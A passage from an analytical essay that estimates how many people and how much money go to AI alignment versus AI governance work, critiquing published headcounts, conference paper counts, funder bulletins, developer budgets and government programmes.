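Counting all of the adjacent workers instead of none makes R eleven times larger, with no change in who is working. Both are extreme assumptions, and it is usually better to estimate a weight between 0 and 1 for each adjacent worker. But even a modest error in that estimate can matter. If the true weight could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, R could be anything from 750 to 1,500.

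*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* attempts a calculation of this kind with effect in place of displacement. It starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. The post treats a unit of this academic work as 80% less effective than a unit aimed directly at AGI.

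For example, suppose C is 90%, CS is 10%, S is 5% and SL is 20%. The relevant share is then 2.8%, or 2,520 of 90,000 academics. After the 80% discount, the overall weight is only 0.56%, but that still adds about 500 people to the pool.

The discount is mostly a guess. One commenter would not have been surprised if research on a relevant topic were only 10% less useful, or 98% less useful, when done without knowing about the catastrophic risk. With the numbers above, academia would contribute about 2,270 people in the first case and 50 in the second. The post's author later wrote that the numbers were wrong overall but the argument was sound, which seems fair. Academia probably adds something that narrow counts miss, but we can't tell from the model whether it adds a tenth to the field or several times the field's size. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* has the same problem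 with its funding estimates. It put academia's contribution at $220,000 when it included only academics from the effective altruism movement, and at as much as $64 million when it included others. It settled on about $1 million a year as a conservative guess.

Weights based on working time are easier to defend. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts only the part of each funder that works on AI safety. For example, Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, of whom 119 work on grants, and 43 of those are in AI-focused teams. Manifund adds a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff to reach a total of 75. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) uses a simpler method for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of work on AI risk. It assigns each of 89 grant recipients to one or two causes based on the recipient's website, and divides the money accordingly.

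The value of w is the share of a person's time spent on safety multiplied by the share of that safety work a newcomer would otherwise do. If an engineer spends 40% of the week on safety, and a newcomer would otherwise do half of that work, w is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

### The same rule for both fields

A comparison of how neglected alignment and governance are is fair only if the same rule decides who counts in each field. Suppose each field has 500 dedicated people and 5,000 adjacent ones, and the two are otherwise alike. Counting only the dedicated people in alignment but both groups in governance gives 500 and 5,500, which makes alignment look eleven times as neglected. Swapping the rules makes governance look eleven times as neglected instead. The difference comes entirely from the choice of rules, even if both counts are accurate.

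Published counts can unintentionally apply a stricter standard to some kinds of work than to others. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, from 2022, required technical work to be "directly related to AI safety". Non-technical work only had to be related to subjects such as AI governance and policy, a definition broad enough to include the post itself.

Some of this unevenness remains in the 2025 update. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes teams at AI developers that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, but its author says it may miss many people who work on safety part of the time. Its non-technical count includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A researcher there commented that the centre also covers broad questions of ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were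 relevant. The author replied that the figures were meant to include only the part of each organisation focused on AI safety, and offered to lower this one.

The researcher expected the same problem at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. If only a quarter of the people at the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute counted, the total of nearly 500 non-technical people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would fall by about 40. That is small compared with the hundreds of academics a broader rule might add to the technical side. But a broader rule would have to apply to governance too, and another commenter pointed to a "gigantic literature" on AI governance in the social sciences. A consistent count would also have to assign a weight to those scholars, and to privacy regulators and product-safety inspectors whose work overlaps with AI.

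In a comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, someone from 80,000 Hours noted that most problems benefit from indirect work. Counting this work changes how problems rank only if some get more of it than others. Alignment may well get more than governance, because companies can earn money from reliable products, but showing this requires counting indirect work for both.

The same rule can give different weights to different people's work. A company engineer and a privacy regulator may both work near catastrophic risk, but one could displace half a day of a newcomer's work each week and the other none. A rule that counts work by its purpose can favour alignment research over regulation even when it is applied equally to both, because alignment researchers often explain in public why their work matters, while an official may enforce a safety law simply because it is the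 law.

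## Counting people

Most headcounts of the field use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time, so two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on AI safety make one FTE. In 2022 *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* arrived at about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author counted again three years later, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the totals at about 600 and 500. The detailed figures are:

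| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 277 (range 99–558) | 604 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 86 (range 41–203) | 489 |
| Technical FTEs per non-technical FTE | 3.2 | 1.2 |

On these figures, governance was by far the smaller field in 2022 but had almost caught up by 2025. Besides alignment, the technical column includes companies that protect AI products from attack and organisations such as METR that test models for dangerous abilities.

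### How the author counted

For each organisation in the 2025 count, the author looked at the team page, the LinkedIn profile and published work. The final number was "an intuitive guess" based on this information. Large developers don't publish staff lists by topic, so the author read their safety research agendas and estimated how many people the work would take.

The 2022 count used similar sources, but its author also asked people at some of the organisations and gave a range for every row. The range for the technical total, 99 to 558, is too wide because it adds up all the low ends and all the high ends, and the author is unlikely to have guessed too high for every organisation at once. The 2025 count isn't more certain just because it gives no ranges.

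The non-technical figures are less reliable than the technical ones. When the 2022 post first appeared, one commenter thought its non-technical total of 93 should be about 55. The author then cut the estimate for the Leverhulme Centre from 10 people to 4 and its upper limit from 70 to 10, and removed two organisations that turned out to have no full-time researchers. The author considered the technical estimate more accurate, partly because technical research is easier to define and partly because the author had spent more time on it.

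### Adding up the rows

The 69 rows of the 2025 technical table add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without the 25 people at three organisations that had closed by then. The total printed under the table is 645, left over from an earlier version. After a reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 people, the author replaced the two rows with a single row of 30 but did not change the total. The 45 rows of the non-technical table add up to 489, although the text mentions 49 organisations and 500 people. The stated staff totals differ from the sums of the rows by less than 3%.

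A change in who was counted matters more. The 2022 technical total included 80 people, more than a quarter of it, in a row called "Other". These were independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes whom the author had found on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The 2025 table has no such row. Without it, the 2022 total is 197, so the number of people at listed organisations tripled in three years, while the overall technical total doubled. Adding another 80 people outside those organisations in 2025 would bring that year's technical total to 684.

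The non-technical total has the opposite problem, because much of its growth comes from listing more organisations. The 12 organisations named in both years grew from 76 people to 166. Organisations founded after 2022 account for another 195. The remaining 128 people work at 13 organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's table, including The Future Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Some of these were smaller in 2022, so the count did not miss all 128 people, but it missed enough that governance was probably never as small as a third of the technical field.

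### Growth rates built on a shortcut

The author fitted curves to both fields and reported growth of 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones. The author estimated the headcount for each year since 2010 by assuming that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in the data from 2010, the year DeepMind was founded.

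This shortcut makes the early totals too high. The rows imply 56 technical FTEs in 2015 and 108 in 2016. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing what would have counted as research on existential risk from AI. The author agreed that the figure was too high and suggested it would be better to model each organisation as starting with one person and growing steadily. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) estimated that about 100 people worldwide were fully engaged in the work that year. That is close to 108, but it may use a broader definition of the field, since Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours later estimated that there were about 30 people in 2017.

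If the early totals are too high, they understate the growth rate. Growth from 56 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 27% a year, but if the field started with 30 people, it is 35%. The 2022 post, which assumed that organisations start from nothing and grow steadily, found 28%. Early totals that are too high would also inflate any estimate of the person-years the field has worked so far.

The 30% annual growth rate for non-technical work is even less meaningful. The author found that a straight line fits that data well, which means that the number of people added each year is constant and percentage growth keeps falling. The 30% matches the average annual growth from the 10 people the table implies for 2010 to the 489 in 2025, but all 10 are DeepMind's present governance staff. Between 2022 and 2025, the same rows grow by about 18% a year. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as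 an interest on Google Scholar may be a better sign of rapid growth. It rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, though anyone can choose that label.

Another commenter noticed that the new post's count of technical researchers in 2016 was more than 100, up from fewer than 50 in the old post. The commenter suspected that each year the author discovers some people who have long been in the field, so the present total is also too low. If past revisions are a guide, the true number would be 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

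The author replied that the list had become longer and that the new shortcut also raises the estimates for past years. The shortcut weakens the commenter's argument, because it would raise the 2016 figure even if nobody had been missing. But the longer list supports the argument, because university groups that existed well before 2022, such as Sharon Li's in Wisconsin, entered the table only in 2025, and there is no reason to think they were the last ones missing. If both fields are undercounted by the same proportion, though, their relative size stays the same.

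### The large developers

The technical table lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Google DeepMind has no more people than Apart Research, which runs hackathons, and OpenAI's figure is down from 20 in the 2022 count. The low numbers surprised one reader, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The author accepted that the figures might be too low, even for full-time safety teams, because the companies were growing fast.

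The companies could settle this but mostly haven't. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), developers could describe each team that works mainly on technical safety research and give its approximate number of technical FTEs. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. OpenAI did list eight subteams and projects, which would average about two people each if the total were fifteen.

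Outside estimates from 2026 are much higher. Olson (2026) wrote in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news-curation site, Olson counted about 373 such people among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

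This count is as rough as the one it would replace. As Mentat points out, the columnist doesn't define a safety role, and alignment research, content moderation and policy are different jobs. Replacing the 85 people the 2025 table lists at the same companies with 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to 892, near the lower end of the range that the commenter on the 2025 count suggested. The number of technical people for each non-technical one would rise from 1.2 to 1.8. If only half of the 373 do technical safety research, the total would be about 705 and the ratio 1.4.

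### Counting papers instead

Counting published papers avoids having to guess how many people a team page represents. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Its main purpose was to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, but the classification also measures the field's growth. It counted 2,182 papers as safety research, defined as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. It classified papers on discrimination and papers on making ordinary models more reliable separately.

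A separate 2026 count covered only the three largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 onwards, and found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794. For the years where both counts have figures, they look like this:

| Year | Ten conferences (Silva) | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 papers (0.5%) | 26 papers (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 papers (1.5%) | 101 papers (1.5%) |
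| 2024 | 580 papers (4.0%) | 370 papers (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 papers (6.4%) | 744 papers (6.1%) |

Safety papers made up 0.3% of papers at the three conferences in 2019, 0.7% in 2021 and 1.0% in 2022. In 2026 the share reached 8.3%, with 999 safety papers before NeurIPS had taken place. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) put the share of safety-relevant papers at top conferences at about 2%, which fits the table. The table's two columns agree closely, but they only weakly confirm each other because the ten conferences include the other three, and both counts used similar definitions and DeepSeek language models.

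Silva also tested how much the result depends on the classifier. A second model agreed in 85% of cases on whether safety was a main concern of a paper, but the two would often agree by chance because most candidate papers pass that test. The definition of safety probably matters more than the choice of classifier. An earlier classification of overlapping conferences counted robustness and explainability as safety, so its safety class was larger.

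Safety papers increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025. At 21% a year, the technical workforce would have grown by less than half in that time. Some of the difference may come from researchers who now describe their work on language models as safety research but would once have called it something else. But much of it seems to come from people who can't be counted using a list of safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available were, or about one in six.

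Estimating headcount from papers requires a guess at how much work each paper takes. At half a person-year per paper, the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 represent about 640 FTEs. If five-sixths of that work happened outside the known organisations, it would add about 530 people to the technical headcount, nearly doubling it. At a quarter of a person-year per paper, the work outside them would add about 270. Both figures need to be reduced to exclude papers that have little to do with catastrophe.

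Publications are a poor guide to how AI companies divide their staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and found safety's share falling at Anthropic and rising slightly at the other two. Commenters pointed out that the analysis missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes many safety results. They also noted that leading developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications can't show its share of staff. Counts of conference papers also miss safety work. Silva found only two papers on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to, while the 2025 headcount lists about 10 people working on it at Redwood Research alone.

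Paper counts are almost useless for measuring how many people work on governance, because they mostly measure how often a field publishes. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 28 are about technical governance and policy, so technical papers outnumber them by 77 to one. In the headcount, technical people outnumber non-technical ones by only 1.2 to one. People who draft laws or brief ministers don't submit that work to machine-learning conferences. Governance research that does appear there may also be classified as something else. Another 183 papers on governance and law are in the ethics class because they deal with harms such as discrimination.

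### What an FTE leaves out

Counting FTEs gives an experienced research leader and a new trainee the same weight. In the summer of 2022 the training programme MATS had about 6 mentors and 31 fellows, according to a commenter on that year's headcount. Output also varies widely between people. The person who made the headcount fitted a standard formula to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, where about 80 people had written one post, 16 two and 6 three. Under that formula, doubling the number of people doubles the number of posts only if the newcomers include as many prolific writers as the existing group. A field that grows mainly by adding trainees therefore gains less capacity than its headcount suggests. It may also have more room for an experienced newcomer, who could supervise the trainees.

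Counts of people easily miss part-time contributors. Measuring in full-time equivalents can in principle include them, but outsiders cannot see how many hours they spend on safety. The 2022 post was meant to measure full-time equivalents but counted only people who worked on safety full time. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to count each person once, by primary team, which also leaves out an engineer on another team who works on safety one day a week. The same problem arises in governance, where a civil servant or a member of parliament may deal with AI risk for one week in ten.

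AI agents now do part of the research, but headcounts don't include them. For Silva's paper count, a language model reviewed 69,290 abstracts, which would take a person about three years of full-time work at five minutes each. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI lists a team for automating alignment research among its safety teams.

AI agents have little effect on neglectedness if everyone has the same ones. Suppose they double the output of all 604 technical researchers. The field then does the work of 1,208 people, but a newcomer with the same agents does the work of two, and so still adds one part in 604. The result changes when agents depend on money and computing power that the newcomer lacks. If companies run agents that do the work of another 600 researchers, a newcomer without any adds only one part in about 1,200. This shift has probably gone further in technical research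 than in governance, since an agent can run an experiment overnight but can't build a minister's trust. For a newcomer without a large computing budget, a headcount may therefore make alignment look more neglected than it is.

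## Counting money

Counting money captures resources that a headcount misses, such as computing power, AI agents and advertising. Philanthropists, AI developers, governments and political donors all fund work on catastrophic AI risk. Philanthropic funding is the easiest to track. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by 2023 Open Philanthropy alone was spending about $46 million a year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) about $30 million, compared with about $9 million for the whole field in 2017.

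### Adding up the philanthropists

Manifund, which makes small grants itself, regularly updates its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The edition of 1 November 2026 covers 13 funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Forecast by a staff member |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Guess from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
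| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Planned maximum for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Plan in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Results of its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own estimate for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | Mostly estimates |
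| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

The total more than triples in a year, but most of the 2026 column is planned giving, and plans can be far off. SFF expected its main round to give $14–28 million in 2026 but recommended $63 million. The growth is also somewhat overstated because the total counts missing 2025 figures as zero. For example, Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, has no figure for 2025, though it raised and deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months.

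One of the larger errors in Manifund's first edition probably came from doubling a half-year figure. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, had directed $89 million to AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. Manifund doubled the $177 million difference to estimate the full 2026 total. Doubling works if donors give at a steady pace, but it counts a few large spring gifts twice. Manifund later switched to Longview's own target of $200 million, which lowered the estimate by about $150 million.

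Regranting also inflates the total slightly. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million for three years. BlueDot now makes its own grants, and both organisations have rows in the bulletin. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons distributes money from several other funders. BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons together account for $64 million of the 2026 column. Even if all of it came from other funders on the list, removing it would lower the total by only 3.5%.

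The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a bigger problem. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". It also planned to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year. Manifund guessed the safety share from these two figures. But the foundation had not published a list of the grants by November, and AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If a tenth of the $250 million concerns catastrophic AI risk, the row should be $25 million.

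Other rows have the same fault on a smaller scale. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. The 2025 SFF row also counts all of SFF's giving, but only about 86% of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

Funding totals leave out some grants. The bulletin takes Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure from a public database that is incomplete and keeps changing. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for one of the two funds it covers fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because someone had redated or reclassified grants. Grants from general foundations are also easy to overlook. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, worth $450,000 together, for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The foundation filed one under "Special Initiatives"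 and the other under democracy and rights.

Manifund is trying to record more of these grants in a database called Trace. It listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when Manifund published *Announcing Trace* in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. Trace includes guesses for funders that don't report their giving, and these can differ from the figures in Manifund's own bulletin. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, Trace lists $25 million and the bulletin lists $40 million.

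Without the OpenAI Foundation and the three regranters, the 2026 total would still be about $1.54 billion, so philanthropy has clearly grown fast, whatever the exact figure. But the bulletin does not divide the money between alignment and governance, which is needed to compare the two fields.

### Coefficient Giving's technical and policy grants

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the bulletin's total in both years and has published separate figures for its technical and policy teams. Its technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Better models had made safety experiments more tractable, and the team concluded that the field was now limited more by a lack of money and people than by a lack of useful research ideas. It published a detailed call for proposals and made more than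 200 grants.

The closest comparable figure for policy is the more than $140 million that Coefficient Giving's AI Governance & Policy team moved in 2025, according to the organization's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that governance funding across the field had already risen sharply after the release of ChatGPT. By the two teams' figures, technical work received about 1.1 times as much money as policy in 2025, close to that year's headcount ratio of 1.2.

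This near tie depends on which team funds which work. The policy team also funds information security, evaluations of AI models and methods for verifying international agreements, all of which need engineers. If a quarter of its $140 million went to such technical work, counting that money as technical would give $192 million for technical work and $105 million for governance, a ratio of 1.8.

A single grant can pay for several kinds of work. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the description of a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving to the research organisation FAR.AI, which covers a larger technical team, a fellowship programme and a governance team over three years. FAR.AI's own announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, combines money from Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and others. Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals therefore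 counts the same dollars twice.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives a third set of figures. It puts the funder's commitments to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, but it is unclear whether these totals include policy. If they exclude it, security and fieldbuilding received $194 million in 2025, and all of Coefficient Giving's AI grants came to about $490 million, well above the $409 million in the bulletin. If they include it, security and fieldbuilding received only about $54 million. Policy and security grants probably overlap in either case, since the policy team funds information security.

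The scope of the $1 billion forecast for 2026 has also changed. In the job advertisement, it covered AI and biosecurity together. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, applied it to AI grants from Coefficient Giving's main donor alone. By September, the organisation expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, plus further money for biosecurity. Its plans may have grown during the year. In March, the chief executive had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because staff were spending time on starting new organisations.

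Comparing the governance team's 2025 and 2026 totals will also be misleading, because Coefficient Giving has moved US AI policy from that team to a new one under Caleb Watney. Each new grantmaker on the new team should allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. The governance team's spending could therefore fall while total policy funding rises.

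For philanthropy as a whole, the published totals are not enough to tell whether alignment or governance receives more money. If the bulletin's $566 million for 2025 includes the grants of both Coefficient Giving teams, $269 million of it has no published split between the two fields. Depending on how that money is divided, the result could be anywhere from alignment having three times as much as governance to governance having 2.6 times as much as alignment. The actual split is probably much closer to even, because several of the remaining funders support both fields.

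### Three policy grants out of 158

A 2026 EA Forum post for donors found a much more lopsided result. Of the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's AI fund listed for 2025, the post counted three for policy work, or about 2%. They went to the research organisation RAND, to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and to Training for Good for a policy fellowship.

A commenter replied that there were many more. Among grants of over $1 million alone, the commenter named the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author then admitted searching for the word "policy", which would miss organisations with "governance" in their names. The list was also incomplete, as the author had suspected. Manifund later counted 189 grants for that year in the same fund.

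Counting grants would have misled donors even with a better search, because a fund can make a hundred small technical grants and a few very large policy grants. The governance team's $140 million shows that policy received more than 2% of the money. Someone sorting grants should choose the categories first, then read what each grant pays for and add up the dollars.

Careful readers will still disagree about how to classify some grants. Tarbell supports journalism about AI, which may shape how the public and politicians think but isn't policy analysis. Epoch AI, which received $68 million over three years, measures what AI models can do and studies the economics of AI. Both alignment researchers and governments can use that work. Trace mostly uses AI to sort grants, and Manifund warns that the tags may be inaccurate. The largest grants are worth checking by hand, because misfiling the FAR.AI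 grant would move as much money as misfiling a hundred grants of $287,000.

The forum post's author was mainly looking for a narrower set of groups, those that American law allows to lobby without limit. The correction made less difference there, because the author thought all the organisations the commenter named were ordinary charities.

### Charity money and lobbying money

US tax law classifies nonprofits by the section of the tax code they fall under. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Donors can deduct gifts to it from their taxable income, but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support or oppose political candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit, provided that its main purpose is social welfare, but donors cannot deduct gifts to it.

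A dollar given to a lobbying group costs a donor more than a dollar given to a charity, because only the charitable gift is tax-deductible. The post gives the example of someone with an income of $5 million who donates $1 million to a charity. Under the rules for 2026, the first $25,000 of the gift, equal to 0.5% of the donor's income, is not deductible. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves 35% of that amount in tax, or $341,250. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, the same as giving $658,750 to a lobbying group.

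Many large donors cannot switch to funding 501(c)(4) groups. Most donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already given to charity) and corporate matching schemes do not support them. Private foundations can, but only for non-partisan work and with extra paperwork. The post also argues that Coefficient Giving worries about its reputation when advocacy opposes particular companies. It reports finding only one sizeable grant to a 501(c)(4) group in Coefficient Giving's database, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

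Groups must publicly report what they spend on federal lobbying. The Center for AI Safety's action fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying, though not all of it concerned AI. Donations to 501(c)(4) groups are harder to trace, because these groups generally do not have to name their donors. One known gift is $20 million from Anthropic to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is over 60 times what the action fund spent on lobbying, so a single undisclosed gift of that size could greatly change any total. Almost all political giving belongs on the governance side of the comparison, since lobbying does little for alignment research except help it win public funding.

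A combined total can hide a shortage of one kind of money. Suppose governance has $150 million a year, of which $147 million is charity money and $3 million can be spent on lobbying without limit. One more dollar for lobbying adds one part in 3 million to the lobbying budget, but only one part in 150 million to the total. If the two kinds of money cannot replace each other, each has logarithmic returns, and lobbying matters as much as everything else the field does, that dollar is 50 times as valuable as it would appear from the combined total. The advantage disappears if doubling the lobbying budget would bring only a fiftieth of the progress that doubling the whole budget would.

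In practice the two can partly replace each other. A charity can publish research that lobbyists use, brief officials and campaign in public. One commenter on the post thought the distinction between research and advocacy mattered more than the legal one, and pointed out that advocacy charities such as Palisade and PauseAI US were short of money too. The author agreed, but kept using the legal distinction to show which donors can fill the gap.

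Even charitable money varies in how soon it can be granted and how much recipients value it. Muehlhauser wrote that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars in grants are usually delayed by a year because nobody has time to investigate them. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. A commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF found this puzzling and named five existing organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but replied that an organisation may want a wider range of funders, may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or may be able to spend more only on work that falls below Coefficient Giving's bar. An organisation that already depends on Coefficient Giving may therefore value $1 million from another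 funder more than another $1 million from Coefficient Giving.

### What developers spend

AI developers give some money to outside researchers. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund that has received over $10 million since late 2023 from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing that it valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

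Their internal spending is harder to pin down. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated it with a simple formula:

spending = size of the safety team × average salary × 2

The factor of 2 covers taxes, benefits, offices and computing. The author chose it as a compromise between the ratios of total expenses to wages in two nonprofits' tax returns, which were 1.6 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 at Redwood Research. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the much smaller Conjecture, the formula gave a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. The author thought this was probably too low, because large companies spend more on computing than nonprofits do.

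The same method gives very different totals with newer headcounts. The overview assumed that a safety employee at OpenAI or Anthropic cost about $600,000 a year in total. At that rate, the 85 people listed at four leading developers in the 2025 headcount would cost $51 million a year, and the 373 people Olson counted in 2026 would cost $224 million.

Even $600,000 now looks low. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. At $2 million per person, Olson's 373 people would cost $746 million, more than every funder in the bulletin gave in 2025. The estimate has risen from $51 million to $746 million with no increase in the amount of research. Paying researchers more doesn't reduce the work left for newcomers, so someone measuring neglectedness should discount the part of the estimate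 that only reflects high salaries.

Developers' governance spending appears to be much smaller. The 2025 headcount lists ten governance staff at Google DeepMind, who would cost about $4 million a year at the overview's figure of $400,000 each. Companies also pay many people to influence legislation, but lobbyists who work against safety rules do not belong in the total.

### Government programmes

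Governments usually announce a programme's total budget, but much less often say how much of it is for work on catastrophic risk. In 2022 the UK's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI. The subjects included health, agriculture, the creative industries and defence, as well as responsible and trustworthy AI. If a tenth of the money went to work relevant to alignment, that work would receive about £12 million over several years. But the tenth is a guess, and the announcement doesn't rule out half or twice as much.

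Mixed funding makes double counting likely here too. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but it does not publish how much each gave. Adding the whole sum to the philanthropic total would count some of it twice, while leaving it out would omit the government's share.

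The American agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation also run AI Forge, which pays universities for research on interpretability, control and robustness. Its second round offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Such awards are some of the easiest government money to classify because they clearly belong to alignment.

Governance money is more likely to be part of a general budget. A civil servant who spends part of the week on AI law draws a salary from a ministry that also deals with broadband and postal services, so the work has no separate budget line. Even money with a clear label can be hard to assign. In 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce that would work on communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, all of which sounds like governance. The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute. Going by the announcement,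 we would count all £100 million as governance money, but dividing it in proportion to the institute's staff in the 2025 headcount would assign two-thirds to technical work.

### When money and headcount disagree

A technical researcher who trains models needs expensive computing, while a policy analyst mostly needs a desk and some train tickets. The ratios from the overview show how much difference this can make. Suppose both earn $150,000 a year. In an organisation with Redwood's ratio of 3.3, each person costs $495,000. With MIRI's ratio of 1.6, each costs $240,000. Now give the technical field the higher cost and a larger budget:

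| | Technical work | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $60 million | $40 million |
| Cost per person | $495,000 | $240,000 |
| People | 121 | 167 |

Governance has a budget a third smaller than technical work's, but more people work on it (167, compared with 121 on technical work). Governance is therefore the more neglected field when measured by money, but not when measured by people.

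Coefficient Giving's technical and policy teams granted similar amounts, but at the same costs per person, the policy grants would pay for many more people. The technical team's $157 million would pay for about 317 people for a year, and the policy team's $140 million for about 583. These numbers are only illustrative, because costs also vary within each field. MIRI was itself an alignment organisation, but its theorists needed little computing, and a governance campaign that buys television advertising can cost more per employee than a laboratory.

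The gap between dollars and people is probably widening in technical research. Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the technical workforce is growing by about 21% a year, according to the 2025 headcount. Some of the grants cover several years, which exaggerates the difference. But Coefficient Giving also encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and competitive salaries, which would raise spending per person. Alignment will therefore seem to be getting crowded much faster to a donor who tracks funding than to a jobseeker who counts people.

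## Effort per year or effort so far

A headcount and an annual budget both measure a flow, which means resources used per year. A stock is what has accumulated up to a date. If 600 people work on alignment for a year, the flow is 600 person-years, but the stock of effort includes every person-year since the field began. Research, laws, skills and relationships can each be described in both ways:

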